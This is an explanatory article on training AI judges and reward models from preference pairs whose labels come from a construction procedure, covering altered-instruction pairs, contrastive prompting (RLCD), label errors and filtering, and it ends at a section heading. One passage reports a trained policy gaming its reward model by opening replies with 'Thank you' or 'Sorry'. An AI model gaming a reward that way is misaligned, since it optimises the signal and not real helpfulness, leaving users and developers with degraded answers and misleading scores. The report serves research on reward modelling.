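# Training AI judges on response pairs whose better answer is known by construction

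## What a constructed preference label is

In the development of language models, a judge is a language model that says which of two answers to an instruction is better. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, to choose among several drafts of an answer, and to supply the training signal for new models. The input is an instruction and two answers, usually with a prompt that states the criteria. The output is a verdict, A or B, often after some written reasoning. (Some judges may also return a tie; the ones described here choose between A and B.)

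A judge learns what "better" means from preference pairs. Each pair is an instruction with two answers, one labelled better (the chosen answer) and one labelled worse (the rejected answer). Traditionally, people read both answers and picked the better one. Since 2023, several research groups have tried constructed labels instead. They produce the two answers by a procedure that should make one of them worse, and they label that one as rejected without anyone comparing the texts.

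A reward model is closely related to a judge. It gives each answer a single score, and the higher-scoring of two answers counts as preferred. Reward models matter most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers first train a reward model on preference pairs, then adjust the policy, the model that writes the answers, so that its answers score higher. Judges and reward models learn from the same kind of pair, so label quality matters equally for both.

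### The price and shelf life of human labels

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still revises, estimates that one piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes more than ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Human data also takes time to collect. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and much of the early material ends up discarded. His example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000.

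Human preference labels are noisy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) notes that accuracy on some older human-labelled test sets tops out between 60 and 70% because the annotators disagreed so much with each other.

Human labels also go out of date. Annotators compare answers from current models, and the next model writes different answers. A reward model that has learned to tell a muddled answer from a clear one has had little training in comparing two clear ones. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, notes that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on a newer model's output, so Meta gathered fresh human preferences before each new round of tuning. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe the same drift within a single training run, where the policy's answers move away from the ones the reward model learned from.

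A constructed pair takes only computing time to make, and a developer can regenerate the whole set whenever a better model comes out, but this is useful only if the labels are right.

### Three ways a pair trains a judge

The oldest way is to fit scores. It rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score that a reward model gives to answer $y$ for instruction $x$. The gap between the two scores becomes a probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one, through the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

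$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{chosen}) - r(x, \text{rejected})\big)$$

If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the gap is 1, the probability is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. Training widens the gap. At a gap of 3, the probability is about 0.95 and the loss is about 0.05, so further training on the pair has little effect. The probability and the loss depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores changes neither.

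If the label is reversed and the model already scores the truly better answer 3 points higher, the loss jumps to 3.05. The slope of the loss, which sets how hard training pushes on the scores, is 0.95, where a correct label would give 0.05. The wrong label therefore pushes about twenty times as hard as a correct one, and the push is strongest when the model was confident and correct.

A judge trained only to output scores gives no reasons for them. For a judge that writes out its reasoning, developers can sample several judgements of the same pair, keep those whose verdict matches the label, and fine-tune the model on them. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, did this without any human labels. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, used human labels and also kept the failed judgements, training the model to favour judgements with the right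 verdict over those with the wrong one. To make sure they had both kinds, they also told the model which answer to favour and had it write a judgement supporting that answer. Because a model can argue for either answer, filtering by verdict can keep bad reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict. Still, their 7-billion-parameter judge was about as accurate in mathematics as a scoring model trained on the same pairs (85.0% against 84.8%) and more accurate in text creation (72.4% against 69.4%), where the difference was statistically significant.

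The newest of the three is reinforcement learning with the label as the reward. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, receives 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not, and training makes the rewarded outputs more likely. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, added a reward that the judge earned only if it was right with the two answers in both orders, because judges often change their verdict when the order changes. They used the same 22,000 training pairs as EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained by a form of preference-based fine-tuning. On Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that mixes human votes with pairs of right and wrong answers, the switch to reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 67.9% to 69.6% for a judge with 70 billion parameters, and from 54.1% to 59.8% for one with 8 billion. By September 2026, reinforcement learning on the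 verdict was the dominant way to train a judge, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026).

Each of these methods treats the label as correct, and none can fix a mistaken one. Only the second method drops a pair when no sampled judgement agrees with its label.

### Where a label comes from

A developer could write down a constructed preference label before either answer exists, whereas every other kind of label depends on what the answers contain.

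The simplest other kind of preference label comes from a person comparing two answers. AI feedback, the main alternative to constructed labels, replaces the person with a model that reads both answers and picks one. Lee and colleagues gave a large Google model a text and two candidate responses, then measured the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" when naming the better response. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They estimated that a label made this way costs less than a tenth as much as a human label. Such a label can be split, for example 0.6 to 0.4, whereas a constructed label normally puts all the weight on one answer, however close the two are in quality.

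Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. Constructed labels have no typical level of either, because their errors depend on the procedure used to construct them.

A third kind of label comes from checking answers against a known solution. For the mathematics portion of their training set, Whitehouse and colleagues used answers that failed to reach the known result as the rejected ones. These labels are easy to confuse with constructed ones because nobody compares the answers in either case, but here a program has checked the finished answers. This method doesn't work for requests such as advice or an essay, which have no answer key. Large training sets often mix the sources. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a corpus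 of about 26,000 pairs, some labeled by humans and some by automatic checks.

A constructed label needs two premises:

1. The procedure makes one answer worse than the other.
2. People would agree that it is worse.

When the first premise fails, the label is wrong or it ranks one of two equally good answers above the other. When the second fails, the answers differ as planned, but people do not notice the difference or do not mind it. A developer can often test the first premise by inspecting the pairs, but testing the second takes human judgements, which the method was meant to save. Either premise can also hold on average but fail for a given pair.

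### One instruction, four rejected answers

An example instruction is "List three causes of the French Revolution, one sentence each." The chosen answer is a good one, which might say that the crown was close to bankruptcy after costly wars, that the harvest of 1788 failed and bread prices soared, and that the Third Estate paid most of the taxes while nobles and clergy kept their exemptions. Four constructions each produce a different rejected answer.

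| Construction | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| Answer an altered instruction ("List three consequences ...") | The Assembly abolished feudal privileges. The monarchy fell and Louis XVI went to the guillotine. Napoleon took power in 1799. |
| Insert an error | The good list, with its third sentence replaced by: "The defeat at Waterloo had emptied the treasury." |
| Ask for a poor answer | People were unhappy. The king was bad. There were a lot of problems. |
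| Ask a much smaller model | Many people were poor and hungry. The king had spent too much money. The nobles paid hardly any tax. |

The list of consequences is an off-target answer, accurate and competent but useless to someone who asked for causes. The label is close to certain because the alteration was large. If the altered instruction had been "List three economic causes of the French Revolution", its answer would have fully satisfied the original request, and the label would have been no better than chance. The procedure has to change the instruction enough that the new answer fails the original request, but too large a change produces an answer that anyone can reject at a glance.

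The first premise is strongest for the false cause. The two lists differ in a single sentence, and the battle of Waterloo took place in 1815, twenty-six years after the Revolution began. The label is wrong only if the inserted "error" is true or open to dispute. For example, a model asked for a false cause might offer the influence of Voltaire and Rousseau, whose importance historians still debate. The second premise is weaker. If the error were a failed harvest dated 1778 instead of 1788, most readers would miss it and pick either list, although they would all agree once somebody pointed it out. Whether "people would agree" should mean at first reading or after a check depends on whether the judge is meant to imitate readers or to catch what they miss.

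Asking a model for a deliberately bad answer produces a useful pair only if the model complies. It may write a decent answer anyway, or one so silly that telling the two apart teaches the judge nothing. RLCD (2023) runs this risk on every instruction because it generates both answers in a pair from one model, using opposed prompts. For one part of its benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) instructed models to make subtle factual errors, then had two language models check each answer independently and assigned a label only when both checks agreed. The final labels are therefore AI feedback, and the instruction to make errors served only to supply enough wrong answers.

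The label on the smaller model's list is the least certain of the four. The list is plainer than the chosen answer, but every sentence in it is defensible, and a reader in a hurry might prefer it. A label based on which model wrote an answer reflects average quality, so it can be wrong for a given pair. ALMoST, another 2023 method, ranks answers this way, using the size of the model and the quality of its prompt. The label is correct more often when the capability gap between the two models is larger. Wrong labels are concentrated among easy instructions, where the small model does well enough.

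### The human-labelled sets and benchmarks

The second premise needs human judgements as a test, and studies of constructed labels draw on a handful of collections for them.

- **HH-RLHF** is Anthropic's set of conversations with two possible replies each, where an annotator marked the more helpful or the safer one.
- **HelpSteer2** holds 10,679 prompts with two answers each, according to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025). People rated every answer on five attributes; the rating guide in *HelpSteer2* (2024) runs from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues turned the ratings into a preference by a weighted sum in which verbosity counts against an answer.
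- **MT-Bench** is a set of multi-turn conversations for testing chatbots. Human votes on pairs of its answers let researchers compute a judge's agreement rate, the share of pairs on which judge and person pick the same answer.
- **RewardBench** contains about 3,000 instructions, each with a chosen and a rejected answer that people have verified, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Guessing scores 50%.

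Many of RewardBench's pairs are themselves constructed, so a judge trained on constructed pairs is tested on familiar material. In 984 of the pairs, one answer is correct code and the other is buggy code. Others match an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from a 7-billion-parameter model, or an answer to the prompt with one written for a similar prompt. People confirmed the labels, so the pairs are sound. Malik and colleagues built the successor, RewardBench 2, with one good answer among four, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench.

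A judge can improve a lot on RewardBench while barely improving at predicting ordinary human choices. The human half of PPE consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that this half contains 16,038 comparisons among 20 strong models. In *J1*, training on synthetic pairs, most of them built from altered instructions, raised the larger judge's score from 85.4% to 93.3% on RewardBench but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on the Chatbot Arena votes.

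## Answering an altered instruction to get a worse answer

Most of the synthetic pairs that Whitehouse and colleagues used to train J1 came from an altered-instruction method that Wang and colleagues at Meta published in August 2024. Wang's team called its own judge the Self-Taught Evaluator.

### Building the pair

Wang and colleagues started from WildChat, a collection of about a million logged conversations between users and ChatGPT. They used Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, an open model from Mistral, to sort the instructions into categories such as coding, creative writing and summarisation. They kept 20,582 from the reasoning category, which they expected to be challenging. A second model did rate these instructions as more complex than WildChat as a whole, with more logic and science and less about relationships and entertainment.

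Each selected instruction then goes through four steps:

1. Mixtral answers the instruction as it would for any user. This is the chosen answer.
2. Mixtral reads the instruction together with that answer and writes a modified instruction, "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the user's.
3. In the same output, Mixtral writes a high-quality answer to the modified instruction, one that should not be a good answer to the original. This is the rejected answer.
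4. A random draw decides which answer appears as A and which as B. Without it, a judge could get every pair right by always naming the same position.

The prompt contains the chosen answer, so the model can copy its length and layout. In the one training pair that Wang and colleagues printed, the two answers match almost line by line. The judge sees only the original instruction, not the modified one.

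### Five rounds from the same starting point

The judge began as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with 70 billion parameters. For each pair, Wang and colleagues sampled 15 judgements and kept one at random from those that matched the constructed label, dropping the pair if none did. They also balanced the numbers of "A is better" and "B is better" examples and computed the training loss only on the judgement, so the model was trained to judge answers rather than write them.

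Mixtral wrote the judgements for the first round. In each later round the newest judge wrote them, but training restarted from the original Llama model. Wang and colleagues expected the training set to grow as the judge improved, because a better judge would match the label on more pairs. Harder pairs would then enter later, as in a curriculum.

The untrained Llama model scored 75.4 on RewardBench. The five rounds of training raised this to 83.9, 86.0, 87.5, 87.7 and 88.3, so about two thirds of the gain came from the first round. Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. The judge still favored the second answer despite the random answer order. The final judge scored 85.5 when the better answer always came first and 91.1 when it always came second, and the reported 88.3 is the average of the two.

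The score also depended on which model wrote the data. After one round, it was 83.9 when Mixtral wrote both the answers and the judgements, 81.4 when Llama wrote both, and 80.0 when Llama judged Mixtral's answers.

### Why a competent answer is the harder lesson

Mixtral wrote the rejected answer after being given a clear request and told to answer it well, so the text should have the grammar, layout and accuracy of its normal work. A reader who saw the lists of causes and consequences of the French Revolution without the instruction would have no reason to prefer either. If the instruction were "List three consequences", the list of consequences would become the better answer.

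When a model writes a bad answer on purpose, the fault is often obvious. A judge can reject "People were unhappy. The king was bad." without reading the instruction, and a judge trained only on such pairs might never learn to check it. Ideally, answering an altered instruction produces a worse answer that differs from the better one only in how well it fits the original instruction, so the judge has to compare the text with that instruction. Real pairs fall short of this ideal, because any other consistent difference between Mixtral's first and second answers also reveals which one is worse.

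Researchers had already used off-target answers to test judges. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it. For 134 of the pairs, they searched the dataset $D$ that an instruction $I$ came from and took its nearest neighbour $I'$ below a similarity threshold $\epsilon$:

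$$I' = \underset{I'' \in D,\ \text{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \text{sim}(I, I'')$$

The function $\text{sim}$ compares numerical representations of the two instructions. The threshold is meant to exclude paraphrases, and taking the maximum excludes unrelated instructions. A weak 7-billion-parameter model then answered the original instruction, while a stronger model or a person wrote the off-target answer, so the wrong answer often read better than the right one.

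Another 92 pairs are closer to Meta's method. GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction and ChatGPT answered it. Zeng and colleagues first tried ChatGPT for both steps, but it almost never wrote a usable altered instruction. GPT-4 mostly swapped a phrase for a related one. For example, it changed a question about how to start a conversation with a stranger into one about how to end one politely.

Zeng and colleagues then made the set harder by running four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate pair in both orders and dropping the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They read and corrected the remaining pairs by hand, and expert annotators agreed with each other on 94% of the benchmark. GPT-4 with a plain prompt picked the right answer in 93.5% of the pairs adapted from ordinary human comparisons, but only in 64.2% of the nearest-neighbour pairs and 76.6% of those with GPT-4's altered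 instructions. A prompt that gave GPT-4 some general rules and had it first write its own criteria and a reference answer raised the last two figures to 85.4% and 89.7%. These results are for 2023 models, on pairs selected because a related model often misjudged them, but they show that a fluent answer to the wrong question could mislead a strong judge.

### Asking for a bad answer instead

Wang and colleagues compared their construction with the obvious alternative of having the model write a bad answer to the original instruction. They kept the instructions and training procedure the same. The judge trained this way scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for the judge trained on off-target answers and 75.4 for the untrained model. The simpler method therefore gave a little under two thirds of the improvement.

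LLMBar suggests a reason for the gap. For one part of the benchmark, Zeng and colleagues told GPT-4 to write answers that looked right but were unhelpful. Most of the answers were either correct or obviously wrong. For example, when asked to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, GPT-4 wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. Only 47 pairs made this way survived the filtering.

The 3.1-point gap is larger than the differences between the scores Wang and colleagues report for what looks like the same one-round setup (83.5, 83.8 and 83.9). But it is smaller than the 3.9-point gap between the best and worst models for writing the data. It also comes from a single prompt for bad answers. The test favours the off-target pairs, too. Lambert and colleagues included LLMBar's pairs in RewardBench, where they make up most of the harder chat category, and the Self-Taught Evaluator gained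 more in that category than in any other. Wang and colleagues did not report how the two judges compared on human votes.

### When the off-target answer is not worse

Zeng and colleagues manually removed the pairs whose altered instruction was too close to the original. Wang and colleagues describe no such step for their training pairs. Their only screen was the judgement filter, which keeps a pair if at least one of its fifteen verdicts agrees with the label.

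**The altered instruction is broader.** Suppose the original is "When did the French Revolution begin?" and the altered version is "Give a short timeline of the French Revolution". A good timeline starts in 1789, so the answer labeled worse still contains what the user wanted. The label is correct only if the reader wants the date without the context.

The label doesn't show which answer is better when the altered instruction means the same as the original. In the training pair that Wang and colleagues printed, the user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers give 35% and use the same formula, but answer A calls the result a percentage difference, answer B calls it a percentage increase, and the label favours A. If anything, B is more precise, because 35% is the increase from 12,000 to 16,200, and some textbooks reserve "percentage difference" for a comparison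 with the average of the two numbers, which gives about 30%. The judgement in the training set gives both answers full marks on four of its five criteria, then prefers A by one mark on the fifth because of its wording, so the judge learned from a reason made up to fit the label. GPT-4 produced near-copies too. For example, it turned a question about why people feel remorse over immoral actions into one about why they feel guilt over unethical behaviour.

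A check can catch this kind of failure because the fault is visible in the rejected answer alone. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026), a paper on document search, treats a search query as a list of requirements, builds each misleading document to break exactly one of them, and records which one. Without such a list, a language model breaks requirements in an uncontrolled way. A developer of judges could likewise list what the original instruction requires and discard any pair whose rejected answer meets every requirement. This would remove the percentage pair, since both answers compare the two numbers correctly.

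**A vague original instruction can make the label arbitrary.** In one pair that Zeng and colleagues took from an older dataset, the instruction was to invert the sentence "The trees were covered with snow." One answer negated the sentence, and the other swapped the trees and the snow. A model building a pair from this instruction might negate the sentence for the chosen answer, then write an altered instruction that asks for inverted word order and answer it with "Covered with snow were the trees." That rejected answer is correct under another reading of the original instruction, so the label only reflects which reading the model thought of first.

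A list of requirements helps less here, because whoever writes it also has to choose a reading of the instruction, and a similar model is likely to choose the same one. It would be better to check whether the altered instruction is a possible reading of the original. Zeng and colleagues repaired their pair by rewriting the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and then correcting the second answer to match.

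**The normal answer is wrong.** In another LLMBar pair, the instruction was to calculate the surface area of a cube with side 4, and the weak model answered 144. The off-target answer, written for a question about how to calculate a cube's surface area in general, gave the formula $6s^2$, which yields the correct 96. The off-target answer would have helped the user more, so the label was wrong until Zeng and colleagues changed 144 to 96.

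Wang and colleagues made wrong normal answers more likely by selecting difficult instructions, on which Mixtral would make more mistakes. An answer key catches these errors in mathematics, and unit tests can do the same for code. For open questions, a developer can sample several normal answers and distrust the pair if they contradict each other, although a model that is consistently wrong will pass. Having a second judge compare the two answers is a weak check because a comparison does not establish whether the preferred answer is any good. The judge may well prefer a wrong normal answer because it at least addresses the question.

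**The off-target answer is what the user needed.** One LLMBar instruction asks what the phrase "smaller fish to fry" means. GPT-4 changed the phrase to "bigger fish to fry", the established idiom and probably the one a real user would have been trying to remember. The chosen answer invents a meaning for the phrase as written (doing small tasks before large ones), while the rejected answer explains the real idiom. Zeng and colleagues kept the label because it is correct under their definition of quality, which is doing what the instruction says. The label is probably wrong for a judge meant to predict which answer a person would find helpful.

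Comparing the answer with the instruction can't catch this, because the instruction is at fault. A model could look for likely slips in the instruction, and it would probably spot the idiom. It could also spot a request to remove a wine stain from wool with bleach, which damages wool. But sometimes what the user needs depends on facts they never typed. A student who asks for the solution to an exercise may need the explanation, and only the student knows whether that is the case.

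### What a check removes

A general check is to have another model compare the finished answers and keep only the pairs where it agrees with the label. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes a version of this for a benchmark of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. A panel of judge models scored the candidates, and a separate judge then compared the chosen and rejected ones directly. Only pairs with the same winner in both steps were kept. Different models generated and judged the candidates. Two people also judged a sample of the pairs, and their agreement with each other (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.71 and 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

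On altered-instruction pairs, such a check would remove many of the near-copies, but it would also make the labels partly AI feedback. The bigger problem is that it would remove good pairs. If the checking model disagrees with a label, either the label is wrong or the pair is hard and the model got it wrong, and the hard pairs are the ones most worth training on. Zeng and colleagues filtered in the opposite direction, keeping the pairs that ChatGPT got wrong, and had to read them one by one to separate the hard pairs from the mislabeled ones. That was feasible for a few hundred pairs but isn't for 20,582, although a developer could read a random few hundred and estimate the error rate.

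### Later judges trained on the same construction

Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, reused the WildChat pairs of Wang and colleagues to train EvalPlanner, and added mathematics problems with known answers. J1 used the same data, so any mislabelled pairs they shared would have been in the training data of all three judges.

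| Judge | Altered-instruction data | Mathematics pairs | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator, by Wang and colleagues | 20,582 instructions | none in the main experiment | Fine-tuning on one judgement per pair that reached the label |
| EvalPlanner, by Saha and colleagues | 17,588 pairs | 4,141 | Fine-tuning, then two rounds of preference training on judgements |
| J1, by Whitehouse and colleagues | about 17,000 pairs | about 5,000 | Reinforcement learning with the label as the reward |

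EvalPlanner writes an evaluation plan from the instruction alone, then reads both answers and carries out the plan. This suits off-target answers, because the judge has already written down what the instruction requires when it reads a polished answer to a different instruction. For each pair, Saha and colleagues sampled five plans and carried out each one eight times, four in each answer order, for 40 judgements in total. They first fine-tuned the model on judgements that matched the label. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make one output more likely than another, to favour judgements that matched the label over those that didn't. If a pair is mislabelled, DPO makes the sound judgements less likely.

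The trained judge scored 93.9 on RewardBench, up from 84.0 for the Llama-3.1 model it started from. Adding more pairs helped little by itself, as one round of DPO reached 92.3 with 5,000 pairs and 92.5 with all 22,000. The higher score came from splitting the data and having the first-round judge write new judgements for the remaining 17,000 pairs.

Saha and colleagues also trained judges on 2,500 pairs of a single kind. This shows what the altered-instruction pairs contribute.

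| RewardBench category | Before training | Altered-instruction pairs only | Mathematics pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder chat | 70.2 | 82.9 | 79.8 |
| Safety | 82.8 | 91.7 | 90.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.0 | 89.3 | 93.4 |

The altered-instruction pairs helped more with harder chat, as expected, since much of that category comes from LLMBar. But training on mathematics alone, with no off-target answers, gave about three quarters of the same gain. Much of what the judge learned must therefore have been general, such as checking an answer carefully before giving a verdict, and the off-target answers added only a few points.

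To apply J1's reward for being right in both answer orders, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of a pair into the same training batch. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, on the part of PPE with right and wrong answers, the reward raised the share of pairs it got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9% and lowered the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%.

They also trained a version that sees only one answer at a time. It scores each answer from 0 to 10 and is rewarded if the chosen answer scores higher. At the same size, this judge ranked the right answer higher in 53.8% of the pairs. Altered-instruction pairs suit this training well because an answer to the wrong question is bad regardless of what it is compared with.

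*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) uses a similar loop to train judges of answers about images. For open questions, it makes the worse answer by putting errors into a good one instead of altering the instruction. Each round also continues training the previous round's judge, whereas Wang and colleagues restarted from the seed model.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) applies the altered-instruction method to image generation. The method edits a few words of the prompt, then uses the image model Qwen-Image to render both versions from the same random seed. The shared seed removes one source of accidental difference between the images, a control that was missing for Mixtral's two text answers.

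*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (October 2026) builds training pairs for small judges that score one answer at a time. Each pair contains an answer that meets a stated criterion and a counterfactual one that does not, and an audit verifies that the label flips between them. The WildChat pairs had no such verification. The judges were trained by ordinary fine-tuning, and it is still untested whether DPO or reinforcement learning would produce better judges from the same pairs.

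## Asking one model for a good answer and a bad one

The most direct way to get a worse answer is to ask a model for one. The Self-Taught Evaluator gained less from such answers than from answers to an altered instruction, but this method doesn't require one, and developers can use it for any quality they can name in a short phrase. A year earlier, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had built a full training method on this approach, called reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (*RLCD*).

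### Two prompts, one word apart

Yang and colleagues started from LLaMA, a Meta model trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. They took slightly over 40,000 conversations for each of their two main tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness. LLaMA wrote two versions of the next reply in each conversation, one under a positive prompt $p_+$ and one under a negative prompt $p_-$. The reply written under $p_+$ became the chosen answer, and the one written under $p_-$ became the rejected answer.

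In the helpfulness task, the prompts differed only in a remark just before the reply, either "(giving a helpful response)" or "(giving an unhelpful response)". The harmlessness task used 16 pairs of remarks, such as "(harmless, helpful response)" and "(harmful, unhelpful response)". The assistant's earlier replies in the conversation had the opposite remark, to increase the contrast.

Yang and colleagues say the two prompts should differ as much as possible on the wanted attribute and as little as possible in wording, because any other difference may carry over into the answers. They found it more worthwhile to work on the wording, since LLaMA reacted strongly to small hints. For example, when the positive prompts mentioned politeness, the trained policy soon learned to raise its reward by opening with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many of those mentions.

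Careful prompt wording can't remove every accidental difference between the two answers, because LLaMA writes them separately. *RMBoost*, the method in *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024), draws the label for which answer is better, then has the model write the second answer to fit it.

### Agreement with human labels

Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to train the policy. They tested the reward model on 2,000 human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF. For comparison, they trained another reward model on AI feedback, where LLaMA wrote two replies under the same plain prompt and then picked one. They also checked the training labels with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. All figures below are percentages.

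| Source of labels | Reward model agrees with people: harmlessness | Same: helpfulness | Label agrees with the human-trained model: harmlessness | Same: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback, 7B generator | 35.6 | 60.6 | 44 | 56 |
| RLCD, 7B generator | 52.4 | 64.4 | 54 | 68 |
| AI feedback, 30B generator | 45.7 | 66.2 | 46 | 66 |
| RLCD, 30B generator | 55.9 | 66.7 | 60 | 74 |

RLCD is ahead in every column, but guessing scores 50%, so its harmlessness results are poor. With the larger generator, it leads on helpfulness by only half a point, well within sampling error. The label check suggests that about a quarter of the helpfulness labels and 40% of the harmlessness labels were wrong even at 30 billion parameters. The human-trained model also makes mistakes, though, and its annotators had different instructions from those in the prompts.

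Much of RLCD's lead on harmlessness comes from the weakness of the comparison method. That method scored 35.6%, so far below chance that reversing every verdict would have given 64.4%, the best figure in that column. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which reply is "less harmful" may pick the worse one because the word "harmful" appears in the question. Their scoring prompts also asked for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. When they added a few worked examples to the scoring prompt, AI feedback from the 30B model reached 57.0%, slightly above RLCD, but feedback from the 7B model reached only 40.6%.

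The policies trained with these reward models give indirect evidence about the reward models themselves. With the 7B generator, GPT-4 preferred the RLCD policy's answers to the AI-feedback policy's in 85.4% of the helpfulness comparisons. AI feedback did no better when both replies were generated with the positive prompt, so RLCD's gain came from the contrast between its prompts. But when a fifth of the training pairs for both methods had human labels, the figure fell to 55.8%.

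### Relabelling the same pairs

RLCD differs from AI feedback in how it writes the answers and how it labels them. To test these differences separately, Yang and colleagues kept the RLCD pairs and had the model that wrote them choose the better answer in each. They trained one policy on the original labels and one on the new labels, and used GPT-4 to compare the two policies.

| Task | GPT-4 prefers the policy trained on the prompt's labels, 7B generator | Same, 30B generator |
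|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

At 7B, the model could write a better and a worse reply but could not reliably tell which was which. At 30B, the two kinds of label did about equally well overall, and the new labels were clearly better for story outlines. These figures measure the trained policies rather than the labels directly, and GPT-4 is an imprecise judge of close comparisons. When Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with AI feedback at 30B, GPT-4 agreed with human judges on only 59% of the outlines and 63% of the helpfulness answers.

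A simple model in their appendix shows why the result changes with size. Suppose answer quality varies around an average with standard deviation $\sigma_G$, and the two prompts move that average apart by $\Delta$. A model that compares two answers misjudges the quality of each by a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_D$. For constructed pairs, and for AI feedback on two answers to one prompt, the chances of a correct label are:

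$$P_{\text{constructed}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_G}\right), \qquad P_{\text{compared}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_D}{\sigma_G}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the comparison error is as large as the natural spread in quality, comparison is right 75% of the time, and the prompts have to move the averages about 0.95 standard deviations apart to match it. If the error is half the spread, comparison is right 85% of the time, and the prompts need a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations.

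This model, applied to the helpfulness labels in the first table, implies that the gap between the prompts grew from about 0.66 standard deviations with the 7B generator to 0.91 with the 30B generator, while the comparison error shrank from about 5.2 times the spread to 1.8 times. The larger generator was better both at producing different answers from the two prompts and at comparing answers, but its comparisons improved more.

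Construction can also label close pairs more accurately than comparison does. With a gap of 3, Yang and colleagues calculate that the constructed label is right in 57.4% of the pairs whose true quality differs by at most 0.2, against 52.8% for comparison. However, a gap that wide leaves very few close pairs.

### Whether stronger models still write better than they compare

RLCD's advantage therefore depends on a model being better at writing contrasting answers than at comparing them, as small models often are. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B to rate about 60,000 answers out of 5. It gave about 80% of them a 4, so its ratings were nearly useless for ranking the answers.

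Models quickly get better at comparing answers as they become more capable. In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) collected human labels on 1,000 pairs that Llama 2 models had written under contrasting prompts, then asked several models which answer was less harmful. Llama 2 agreed with the human labels 56.8% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 60.6% at 13 billion and 66.2% at 70 billion. GPT-4 agreed 87.4% of the time.

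The written pairs improve too, particularly with a better prompt. In *PopAlign*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote most of their pairs with Yi-34B-Chat, a model already trained as an assistant, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in a sample of 200. GPT-4 preferred the intended answer in 75.5% of the pairs made with RLCD's short remarks, and in 91.5% when the prompt asked the model to think first about what makes a good or a bad answer. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) reprints that prompt, which begins "Please first consider the principles of crafting a bad response". Wang and colleagues think a fixed remark gives every pair the same kind of contrast, while the thinking step adapts the contrast to the question. PairRM, a smaller model built to rank answers, agreed with only 56.5% of the short-remark labels and 85.5% of the others, so the measured accuracy depends heavily on the checker.

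For the strongest models of 2026, the condition probably fails on everyday questions. They can compare two ordinary answers well, so there is less reason to make one of them bad on purpose. Current practice also suggests this. *RightDiff* (2026) describes training a judge on 55,000 comparisons from a pool of about 109,000 pairs, some of them code with bugs inserted on purpose. A pair enters the pool only if Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, compares the two answers and its verdict matches the existing label. This does not test contrasting prompts, so a direct answer would require repeating the relabelling experiment with a current model.

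Good comparisons also let a developer use more realistic answers. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 answers from the policy for each question and used an existing preference model to pick the best and the worst as a pair. Unlike most replies written to be unhelpful, both are answers the policy would naturally write, so they resemble those the finished reward model will have to score. These pairs improved reward models trained on human data more than RLCD's pairs did, but the method needs a decent preference model to begin with.

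Contrasting prompts still make sense for a developer who has only a small model. Yang and colleagues also expected them to work better on long answers, because a model that compares two long texts has to read both at once.

### Asking for an answer worth 3 out of 10

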